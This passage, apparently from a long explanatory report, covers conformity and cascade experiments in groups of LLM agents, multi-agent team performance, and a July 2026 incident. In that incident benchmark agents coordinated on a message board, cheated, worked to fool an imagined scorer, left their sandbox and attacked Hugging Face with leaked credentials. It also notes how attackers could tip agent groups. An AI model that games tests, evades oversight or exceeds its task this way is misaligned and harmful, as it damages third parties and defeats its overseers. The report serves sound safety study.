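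Because of these two effects, each model has a group size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. This limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Models that scored better on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning had higher limits.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with a figure of about 200 for informal human groups, and conclude that the best models can coordinate on a larger scale than people. The comparison is loose because the human figure is an estimate of how many personal relationships someone can maintain, while the agents only had to read a list. The limits also depend on counting only unanimity as success. At b = 2, about 98 per cent of a group of 1,000 would still share an opinion, which is enough for many purposes.

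### Groups stuck on an opinion they do not favour

Models have preferences on many questions, and these can conflict with their tendency to follow the majority. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly in groups of 50. The pairs ranged from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "cats" and "dogs". As before, an agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and chose one. It had no memory and did not see its own previous choice.

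The researchers recorded how often an agent chose the first opinion for different splits of the list. They then fitted the magnet's full response function, which adds a bias h to m in the formula above.

Two exact measurements would be enough to fit the formula. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose A or B when 60 per cent of the others support B. The average opinion is then −0.2, so the agent's bias towards A must be 0.2 to cancel it. If the agent also chooses A 69 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split (m = 0), b must be 2.

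With these values, also used in the earlier magnet example, a group can stay stuck with only about 6 per cent supporting A. The largest bias at which this can happen depends on b.

| Strength of majority-following (b) | Largest bias (h) at which a group can stay stuck | How often an agent with that bias picks its favourite when others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
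| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

When b is 1 or less, no group gets stuck. When agents follow the majority strongly, a group can get stuck on an opinion that its members would almost never choose if the others were evenly split. A tester who showed each agent an even split would see a clear preference for A and might wrongly conclude that the group could not settle on B.

De Marzo and colleagues expected Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the pairs. The figure was about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. For each of the nine models, they tested the predictions on 20 random pairs, running ten groups per pair and starting each group with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model did not favour. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they returned to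 the favoured side. The equation suits this experiment well because every agent actually responds to the average of all the others.

Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 90 per cent of agents started on biological sex classification, nearly all groups settled there instead. Whatever the starting split, Llama 3.1 8B groups settled on self-identification, and Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels settled on renewable energy. Whether the starting split can change the outcome therefore depends on both the model and the question.

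De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start. As in the naming game, the term does not imply harm. A group that usually prefers pizza is misaligned if it gets stuck on pasta. Most of the other pairs of opinions concern political questions on which people disagree. The researchers warn that a tipped population would depart from human values while each agent still passed standard safety tests. Their experiments do not establish this, because they recorded only which of two phrases an agent chose.

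The same mechanism could still affect choices with real consequences, such as whether to carry out a forbidden request. But a model trained to refuse such requests might have a bias strong enough to keep a group from getting stuck, as Gemma's did on renewable energy. The strength of that bias would have to be measured.

### Temporary pressure and lasting change

Temporary pressure can permanently change a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to groups of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. On gender, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the opinion it did not favour, and the group kept that opinion after they left. On renewable energy, the group returned to the opinion it favoured even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

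If stubborn agents are included in the average that ordinary agents see, the magnet equation also predicts how many of them it takes to tip a group. With b = 2 and h = 0.2 as before, it takes about 40 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones to move a group away from its favourite, but only about 4 to move it back, because the bias then helps. An attacker could use this calculation to find questions on which a group is easy to tip, and an operator could use it to work out how to restore a group that has been tipped.

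Across all the models, the observed thresholds closely followed the predicted ones on average. In some cases, the threshold was below one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones. An attacker might need even fewer, because agents respond to the opinions they see. A few accounts that post very often, or a forged list of opinions, could have the same effect as a real majority.

The researchers also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in steps and found that the group's opinion traced a hysteresis loop, like a magnet's. This is weaker evidence than the groups that stayed tipped, because the program seems to have allowed only about one new choice per agent at each step before measuring. Delay in the agents' responses may therefore account for some of the loop.

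Prompt wording and group size can shift these results. The response function kept its shape under five wordings of the prompt, but b and h changed enough that a group might get stuck on some questions under one wording and not another. De Marzo and colleagues tested three models with lists for groups of 20 to 500 agents. Majority-following stayed about the same or grew slightly stronger in larger groups, while the bias tended to shrink, so large groups may get stuck more easily.

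That conflicts with the 2024 experiments, in which agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew. The two studies used different models and opinions, so the reason for the difference is unclear. An operator using a new model would have to measure the effect of group size before relying on either trend.

### Posts spreading through a network

In the studies described so far, every agent could see every other, but on a social network some accounts follow three others and some follow a hundred. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied how posts spread among 1,000 agents with different numbers of contacts. The agents were copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, instructed to act as social media users trying to maximise engagement.

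Each prompt contained a post and the number of accounts the agent followed that had shared it, such as "3 out of 10", much as visitors to Music Lab saw download counts. The agent answered yes or no when asked whether to share the post. Some randomly chosen agents shared it at the start, and the program asked an agent again whenever another account it followed shared the post. Agents could not take back a share, and the cascade ended when no new agents shared the post.

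The four posts called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police, and a right to own a gun. The researchers used three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155.

To predict the cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured how often a single agent shared a post, given how many contacts it had and how many of them had shared the post. They tested every possible number of sharers for nearly every number of contacts from 1 to 155, asking 200 times for each combination, or about two million queries per post. An agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had.

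The threshold at which these agents shared varied with how many contacts they had, whereas Granovetter's rioters waited for a fixed proportion of the others to act first. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely to share than not once about 30 per cent of them, or about 6, had shared. For an agent with 152 contacts, the threshold was about 10 per cent, or about 15.

An agent may decline a post several times before sharing it, so the researchers had to combine its chances. If f₁ is the probability of sharing when one contact has shared, f₂ the probability when two have, and so on, then

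chance of having shared by the time m contacts have = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

For example, an agent may have a 20 per cent chance of sharing a post after its first contact with it and, if it did not share then, a 50 per cent chance after the second. Its chance of having shared the post after both contacts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent. A mean-field theory for networks uses these probabilities, and how the number of contacts varies between agents, to calculate how far the post will spread. As with the magnet, this means finding a level of sharing that reproduces itself.

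The predictions closely matched the cascades among live agents, including the number of initial sharers a post needed before it suddenly reached most of the network. The largest mismatch was for the post about the police, which spread slightly more easily than predicted.

A good match was to be expected, because the agents had no memory and decided only from the post, the number of contacts who had shared it and their total number of contacts, and the researchers had measured the response to all three. The size of the errors when predictions ignored an agent's total number of contacts is more informative. Baumann and Starnini tried several simpler response functions and compared each prediction with the one from the full measurements. The table averages the errors over the four posts and three networks.

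| Response used for every agent | Average error in the share of agents reached |
|---|---|
| Plain average over all numbers of contacts | 14 percentage points |
| Average weighted by how many agents have each number | 9 points |
| Average weighted by how often a link leads to such an agent | 8 points |
| Response measured with 155 contacts, applied by proportion | 34 points |
| Response measured with 155 contacts, applied by count | 45 points |

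The plain average is a poor choice for a network with hubs. Agents with ten or more contacts make up only 11 per cent of that network but contribute 94 per cent of the average, because the average counts each number of contacts once, however few agents have it. These well-connected agents need a smaller proportion of their contacts to share first, so the average makes every agent too ready to share. It predicted large cascades when 1 per cent of agents or fewer shared at the start, but the cascades actually needed between 4 and 13 per cent. The weighted averages are a fairer comparison, though their smaller errors could still matter a lot to someone predicting whether a post will spread widely.

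The last two rows show that researchers can reach opposite predictions if they test an agent in one large group and apply the result to a network. If they match the proportion of sharers, they treat an agent with one sharing contact out of three like one that has seen a third of a crowd share, and predict that every post spreads from almost any start. If they match the number of sharers, an agent with three contacts can never see enough of them, so they predict that hardly anything spreads.

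A forecaster who ignores the number of contacts can also miss a large cascade. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other posts. On the sparsest network, the plain average put this probability for the gun post at only 45 per cent, and the forecast based on it was that the post would never spread widely. But the post could reach about 73 per cent of agents when fewer than 2 per cent had shared it at the start.

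Averaging introduces no error when every agent has the same number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini started with a network where every agent had seven, then moved links around to make the numbers more unequal without changing the average. The error from using the plain average rose from zero to between 17 and 30 points. They also looked for a correction factor that would make the measurements unnecessary, but the factor needed on the same network differed about twofold between posts. It matters where the average is wrong, and a single number for the overall error doesn't capture that.

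### Fitting a model to groups that talk

The agents described so far could see what others had chosen but not why. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents give reasons. They ran about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, on either mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements to accept or reject. Each agent had its own area of expertise or personal profile. For eight rounds, agents exchanged two-sentence messages with their contacts and revised their opinions. According to its prompt, each agent tended to agree with some contacts, called friendly here, and disagree with others, called unfriendly.

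The model for predicting these groups is again a relative of the magnet. An agent's next opinion depends on the opinions of its friendly contacts, those of its unfriendly contacts, and its own leaning on the question:

probability of agreeing = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = F × friendly total + U × unfriendly total + leaning.

Each contact adds 1 to its total if it agrees and subtracts 1 if it disagrees. F and U are the weights the agent gives to the two kinds of contact.

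El and colleagues observed groups at work and chose the weights and leanings that best reproduced the changes of opinion. De Marzo and Baumann and their co-authors instead invented situations, tested one agent in each, and calculated what a group would do. El and colleagues' method does not require listing every possible situation in advance, but it does require first running groups similar to the ones being predicted. The study therefore tests whether a short rule learned from some groups works for others, but not whether tests of isolated agents would have been enough.

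The rule worked fairly well on new questions and new networks. Under El and colleagues' scoring, assuming that no agent ever changes its mind would get 50 per cent for the next round. The rule scored between 75 and 86 per cent, depending on the model and the type of question. When it had to predict all eight rounds from only the opening opinions, it scored between 61 and 77 per cent.

Knowing who talked to whom sometimes helped a great deal. For GPT-4o mini on political statements in new networks, the rule scored 77 per cent over the eight rounds, compared with 57 per cent for a mean-field version that used only the group's average opinion. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, both scored about 61 per cent.

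The overall pattern of outcomes was easier to predict than the outcome for a particular group. The researchers sorted groups by outcome, such as keeping or reversing their original majority. The predicted share of each type was off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. But when the researchers reran the same agents with the same question and contacts, the type of outcome often changed, as a song's popularity differed between the parallel worlds of Music Lab.

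The fitted weights also suggest why groups tended to agree. Friendly contacts influenced agents much more than unfriendly ones did. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, agents moved slightly towards their unfriendly contacts. Describing a contact as someone to disagree with was therefore usually not enough to keep a group divided.

Discussion made the groups more accurate at mathematics. With all four models, majorities switched from wrong to right answers more often than the reverse. Friendly contacts with the correct answer also had more influence than those with the wrong one. They may have given better reasons, but the model of opinion spread does not include the content of messages, so it cannot be used to test this.

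The gain may not carry over to ordinary use. El and colleagues prompted the agents to give a gut answer without working through the problem, and chose problems on which the agents' first answers varied most. Agents allowed to work through the problems might have had less to learn from each other.

On political statements, opinions drifted to the right with three of the four models. El and colleagues suggest that interaction can amplify a bias the models already have. The result may not hold for political questions in general, because the researchers used only 20 statements and again chose them because the agents' answers varied. It also concerns only the direction of change, so a group that moved to the right could still have ended up left of centre.

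### From these experiments to deployed agents

Many of the agents in these experiments ran on small or old models, and most groups contained only one model. El and colleagues tested one mixture of newer models, with 32 agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their rule scored about 80 per cent when predicting the next round and just under 70 per cent over eight rounds, similar to its scores for the older models. This is encouraging for fitted models, but it does not show whether testing agents in isolation would predict the behaviour of such a group.

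Newer models may also behave differently when they reason before answering. De Marzo and colleagues set GPT-5 mini's reasoning to the minimum and switched reasoning off in the Gemini and Qwen3 models. An agent that reasons might conclude that the other opinions on the list give it no evidence, or that a large majority probably knows something it doesn't. These conclusions would change b in opposite directions, so the published values are a poor guide to what such an agent would do.

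The tasks were simpler than most real work. Agents chose between two options, had no tools, and could not decide whom to contact. They also had little or no memory, and the calculations rely on this limitation. For example, the formula for repeated exposure to a post treats each decision as independent. An agent that remembers declining a post might decline it again to be consistent or give in after several reminders. Tools would add another difficulty, because an agent could check a claim for itself or change something that other agents rely on.

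Within these limits, the predictions support the same conclusion as the naming game, that testing a single agent can predict how a group behaves if the test shows the agent what it would see in the group. The agents' responses depended on how many others they saw and what those others had chosen, so a test has to vary both. A platform has some control over both. For example, showing "20 accounts shared this" instead of "20 out of 100" might change how an agent responds, and therefore how far a post spreads.

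The experiments on opinions and posts do not show that an operator could now forecast a real population in the same way. The researchers wrote the whole prompt, so they knew everything an agent could respond to. The operator of a deployed agent may not know which other agents it will meet, what they will write, or who else can see the exchange. Even with only two numbers in the prompt, Baumann and Starnini needed millions of queries, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

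They suggest starting with one response function for all agents, then measuring a separate one for each persona, and then letting the response depend on an agent's history. At each stage, researchers would compare the prediction with a simulation of the whole group and stop when the two agreed. Any remaining gap between them would indicate how far to trust a forecast based on single agents. None of these four studies has measured that gap for agents with tools and lasting memories.

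## AI agents that organised themselves: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately found a place where they could write to one another. Within about five days, some 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had planned for these agents to form a group, unlike in the experiments on shared words and opinions, where researchers had set up the groups and written the prompts.

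OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with one task, and switched off safeguards that would normally block such work. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, unintentionally. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. During the incident, agents left their test environment and reached the internet.

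### Where the evidence comes from

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the second visit, their transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and nearly all the messages.

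OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions that Wijk and colleagues could investigate. It also removed some details and allowed them to quote only 30 pieces of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased much of the rest. They say that, except where they note it, the cuts hid nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting decisions.

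A bigger problem is that nobody could read so much material in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to search and summarise it. The model made mistakes and often uncritically accepted an agent's view of its own conduct. The investigators cannot rule out that it lied to them. The message counts and direct quotations are therefore probably more reliable than the figures on what motivated the agents.

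### From a request for help to a division of labour

An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board on the evening of 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Many of the first messages were questions, but soon most shared information and ideas, mainly about how to cheat on the test. The board had become a shared memory, so new agents could start from what the others already knew. About ten hours after the first message, an agent appeared with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, meaning that OpenAI had allowed it to work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the research.

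The successor decided there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began giving out work, eventually sending hundreds of assignments. The agents that took them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. But it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents coordinated their own projects, so no single agent directed the whole group.

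Agents also developed rules for working together. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and VETO to block a proposal. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent could write to that location. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The missing agent later returned and thanked it. Elsewhere the rules were a formality, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

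Some conventions had to compete for users, as words do in the naming game. An agent set up the first personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had grown too long. Other agents then copied it, and one of their mailboxes collected 124 entries. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents started signing important messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. At least 19 adopted the scheme that day.

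The board also preserved mistakes. Agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, but from the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into getting past it. Having more agents did not help, because they had drawn the same conclusion from the same paper. The banks that held identical assets faced a similar danger.

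### Recruiters, sacrifices and refusals

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent's reasoning favoured going ahead, but it is unclear whether it did.

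Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, which makes their sacrifices less selfless than they might seem. But that belief rested on the imaginary check, so some may have given up a score they could still have had. One such agent had a very large budget left and worried that it was wasting its chance. It agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself, reasoning that it might have almost nothing to lose.

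The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. Agents hoped to find solutions to their tasks there, or information about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed the method. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join. Among 533 agents active on the board, the share taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent that day.

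Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it might be unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that its task was impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another carried on but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

The group could also restrain its members. An agent with access to stolen email credentials asked the board for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. No agent is known to have tried to alert a human, though Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

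At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them. The attack had largely faded by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Many ordinary agents stopped along with the coordinators, so it is unclear whether the attack faded because the group could not manage without its leaders. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

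### What a forecast from one agent would have missed

Tests of single agents had already shown much of this behaviour. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests. OpenAI later reviewed training records and found agents that copied hidden answers or took control of parts of their environment when a task could not be done as intended. A forecaster who knew this could have predicted that agents given impossible tasks would cheat and look for a way out.

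A forecast based on a short test would also have made the agents look safer than they were. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they could reason for longer.

Even a long test would not have shown how discoveries accumulate. Suppose an attack requires several discoveries, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making each one. If agents work alone, a single agent has to make all of them, but if agents share what they find, each discovery needs to be made only once, by any agent. Assuming these chances are independent, the probability of completing the attack is as follows.

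| Discoveries needed | One agent | At least one of 1,200 agents working alone | 1,200 agents that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.12% | 49% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 830,000 | 34% |

Sharing does not change the chance that somebody succeeds when success takes one discovery, but when it takes three, sharing raises that chance from almost zero to one in three. Real agents that run on the same model probably miss many of the same things, which would make the last column too high. But a tester who ran many agents separately would get the simple sum in the middle column, which would still be badly wrong.

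The group could also learn from actions that ended an agent's run, which a lone agent could not do. On 9 July, an agent tried a risky procedure at another's request and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the procedure had permanently ended that agent's run, and had warned everybody not to repeat it.

Knowledge also outlasted whole populations of agents. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and started signing messages as well. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of a system. Each of those agents would have seemed less dangerous if tested in a clean environment.

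Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. But they add that the agents never achieved their general aim of fooling the scorer, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The rush into the attack might have been easier to predict. A tester could have shown one agent a copy of the board, listing a working method and hundreds of participants, and recorded whether it joined. Such a test would resemble the ones that predicted how opinions and posts spread. It might also have shown whether agents were following the crowd. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but only 21 mentioned helping others. This suggests that a shared aim and a working method may have mattered more than peer pressure.

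To design that test, somebody would have had to imagine the message board or notice that agents had already built one. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to agents using an improvised message board, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of this communication. The agents' earlier behaviour as a group was therefore a better guide to what happened in July than any test of a single agent.

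### Collective cognition, a tribe, or many copies of one model

Baronchelli, the senior researcher on the naming-game experiments, describes the incident as collective cognition. In *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), he argues that the agents pooled memory, discoveries and work, so the group could know and do things that its members could not. He compares this to an ant colony or a scientific community. He says that collective cognition does not require the agents or the group to be conscious, and that the incident was "not an awakening". He concludes that testing every part of a system does not test the system as a whole.

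The evidence that the agents' discoveries accumulated supports his main point. But he wrote before the two detailed reports appeared, and they weaken some of his other claims. He says that the agents pursued their assigned objective with extreme literalness, but their instructions told them to use one particular flaw, and they went to great lengths to avoid doing so. He also treats the return of the message board, after OpenAI had removed an earlier one, as a sign that the group adapted. But OpenAI had erased the old messages, and the agent that started the main board did not know about the board that others had set up a few hours before. OpenAI points out that the research model had been trained while the first boards existed, so the group may not have survived, and new agents may have just repeated a habit.

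Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, calls the agents a tribe because they developed shared norms, made sacrifices for the group and built institutions that gave it continuity, much as early humans did. He thinks "swarm" is the wrong word, since each member of a swarm responds to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock. The spread of mailboxes and signatures fits the description of a tribe well, because agents learned those practices from each other and later arrivals kept them up.

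Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Morris says the agents became conscious of themselves as a community, but writing "we" and "the collective" is not evidence of consciousness. He also likens the agents' attempts to alter their records to the way human communities manage their reputations. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were nearly always trying to fool an automated scorer, and very rarely considered what people would think of them. Language models also learn from a lot of human writing about teams, so an agent that appoints deputies and appeals to promises may be imitating human institutions without having gone through anything like the process that produced those institutions.

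David Krueger, an AI safety researcher quoted in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, goes further than Morris. He compares such a group to a hive of bees that one might even regard as a single mind. The board's records fit this comparison poorly, because agents overwrote each other's work, ignored holds and argued about who should take risks.

One view is that the attack can be explained without a theory of groups. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same research model, and they shared an aim and a notebook, so on this view each copy did what any other would have done in its place. OpenAI's findings give this considerable support. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. During training, agents sometimes used improvised channels even without that tool, and the training process rewarded them for it. Cooperation between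 strangers is less surprising if they are copies of a model that was rewarded for cooperating. Their shared training may also explain why agents immediately understood messages that seem too cryptic for an outsider to follow.

Differences between the agents do not refute this deflationary view. One became a coordinator and another a volunteer, but they had different budgets and had read different messages, and the same model can respond differently to different circumstances. Whether the view is true depends on what "in its place" means. If it means alone with a task, the view is false, because a lone agent would not have had the discoveries or orders posted on the board. If it includes everything on the board at that moment, the view may well be true, but it then does not conflict with Baronchelli's view. Groups in the naming game also consisted of identical copies, yet they reached results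 that a single agent's first answer did not predict. Both views are compatible with weak emergence.

### How to tell the readings apart

The most useful experiment would separate the effect of having many agents from the effect of having a lasting record. Researchers could give one agent a permanent notebook and as much working time as all the agents on the board had in total. If it got equally far, memory and working time would explain the achievements, and having many agents would matter mainly for speed. If it did not, researchers could look for what the group added, such as the ability to learn from members whose runs had ended.

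Another experiment would test how far the group's behaviour reduces to that of its members. Researchers could show single agents many different versions of the board, record what they do, and use the results to predict how a new group would behave. The predictions would have to account for each agent's budget and task. If they were accurate, they would support the more careful form of the deflationary view. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret, because the researchers could test only a small fraction of the possible boards and might have chosen the wrong ones.

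The role of training is easier to check in principle. If models that had never been trained to collaborate formed similar groups, OpenAI's training would be a less important cause. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents do not settle this, because OpenAI also trains its leading models to work together, and because they joined a board where the research model's agents greatly outnumbered them.

If the agents formed a tribe, as Morris suggests, their customs should outlast the agents that started them, and sometimes persist after they stop being useful. Researchers could test this by posting a harmless but pointless rule on a board, gradually replacing every agent, and checking whether newcomers still followed it. They could also ask for sacrifices from agents that knew they were about to pass. Agents that volunteered only when they thought they had nothing to lose would look less like members of a tribe.

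Any such experiment would also have to vary the conditions, because these were unusual. The agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and few safeguards. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products. It is also unknown how most agents would have behaved on the board, since only a small fraction of the tens of thousands launched used it, and those were not a random sample.

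Outsiders cannot currently repeat the incident with the model that drove it. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted its own researchers' access to it. Planned experiments with other large groups of agents can test parts of each explanation, but they cannot show what this model would have done without the board.

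## Teams of AI agents: when more agents help and when they hurt

The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled discoveries that few of them would have made alone, but they also spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. Developers who build teams of AI agents on purpose want the agents to share discoveries without also sharing mistakes. This section covers how well such teams do their work and leaves aside how ethically they act.

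Most teams use one of four arrangements or a mixture of them. Independent agents each attempt the whole task, and a vote combines their answers. A coordinator divides the task among workers and assembles their results. In an open discussion, agents read each other's answers, argue and revise. In a chain, each agent completes one step and passes the result on.

### Votes and chains

Suppose three agents each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

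The team could also do better or worse than either figure. If no two agents missed the same question, the majority would always be right. If each of the three pairs failed together on a different 10 per cent of questions, every agent would still score 80 per cent but the majority would score only 70. In general, a majority can err more often than its average member but never more than twice as often, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Testing each agent separately therefore shows only that the team would score between 70 and 100 per cent, and a closer estimate requires comparing which questions the agents miss.

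Adding voters removes only errors they do not share. In the middle column below, all the agents fail together on one question in ten, and their other errors are independent.

| Voters, each right 80% of the time | Independent errors | Half of each voter's errors shared by all | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% | 80% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 90.0% | 80% |

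*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds the same kind of ceiling in a more general model and fits that model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence and whether adding more would help.

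A chain of agents succeeds only if every step does. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the failures all fell on the same difficult tasks, the chain would succeed 95 per cent of the time. Errors that coincide therefore make a chain more reliable, although they make a vote less reliable.

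A single agent that carries out all ten steps has the same 60 per cent chance of success. A team adds hand-overs and the chance to check work. If each of the nine hand-overs loses something essential 1 per cent of the time, success falls to 55 per cent. If the hand-overs lose nothing and a reviewer catches and repairs half of the failed steps, success rises from 60 to 78 per cent.

### A comparison of five arrangements

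Real tasks mix these effects, so researchers have to measure which is stronger. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, an arrangement of agents, and one of six sets of tasks. Full cost data exist for 180 configurations, covering four of the sets. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent workers, workers with a coordinator, an open discussion, and a hybrid in which workers had a coordinator but could also talk to each other. Teams usually had three workers. A program joined the independent workers' answers together without a vote, so their results provide little evidence about voting.

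| Tasks | One agent | Independent workers | Coordinator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |

Open discussion did best on web research (35 per cent) and office tasks (66 per cent). Every team did much worse than a single agent on crafting. The average effect of using a team was close to zero across all tasks and arrangements.

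Judging from the logs, finance and crafting seem to differ so much because of how the tasks divide. A financial question splits naturally into parts, so one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. The coordinator assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the agent that crafted the item did anything useful, and the others used up the team's budget.

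The software and command-line results are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so its score could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also used two measures of how errors multiplied, which give very different impressions. For the first, they estimated from the logs how much extra work errors caused. For the second, they divided the team's failure rate by a single agent's.

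| Arrangement | Multiplication of errors in the logs | Average success | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Coordinator with workers | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.0 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.0 |
| Open discussion | 7.8 | 47.7% | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.2 |

The last column follows from the average success rates; Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. One agent failed 53 per cent of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often. The figure of 17.2 therefore cannot mean that independent workers gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. The ranking is still informative because a coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. Coordinators were especially good at keeping agents from forgetting something established earlier. The hybrid had the most trouble with misunderstood messages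 and conflicting assignments.

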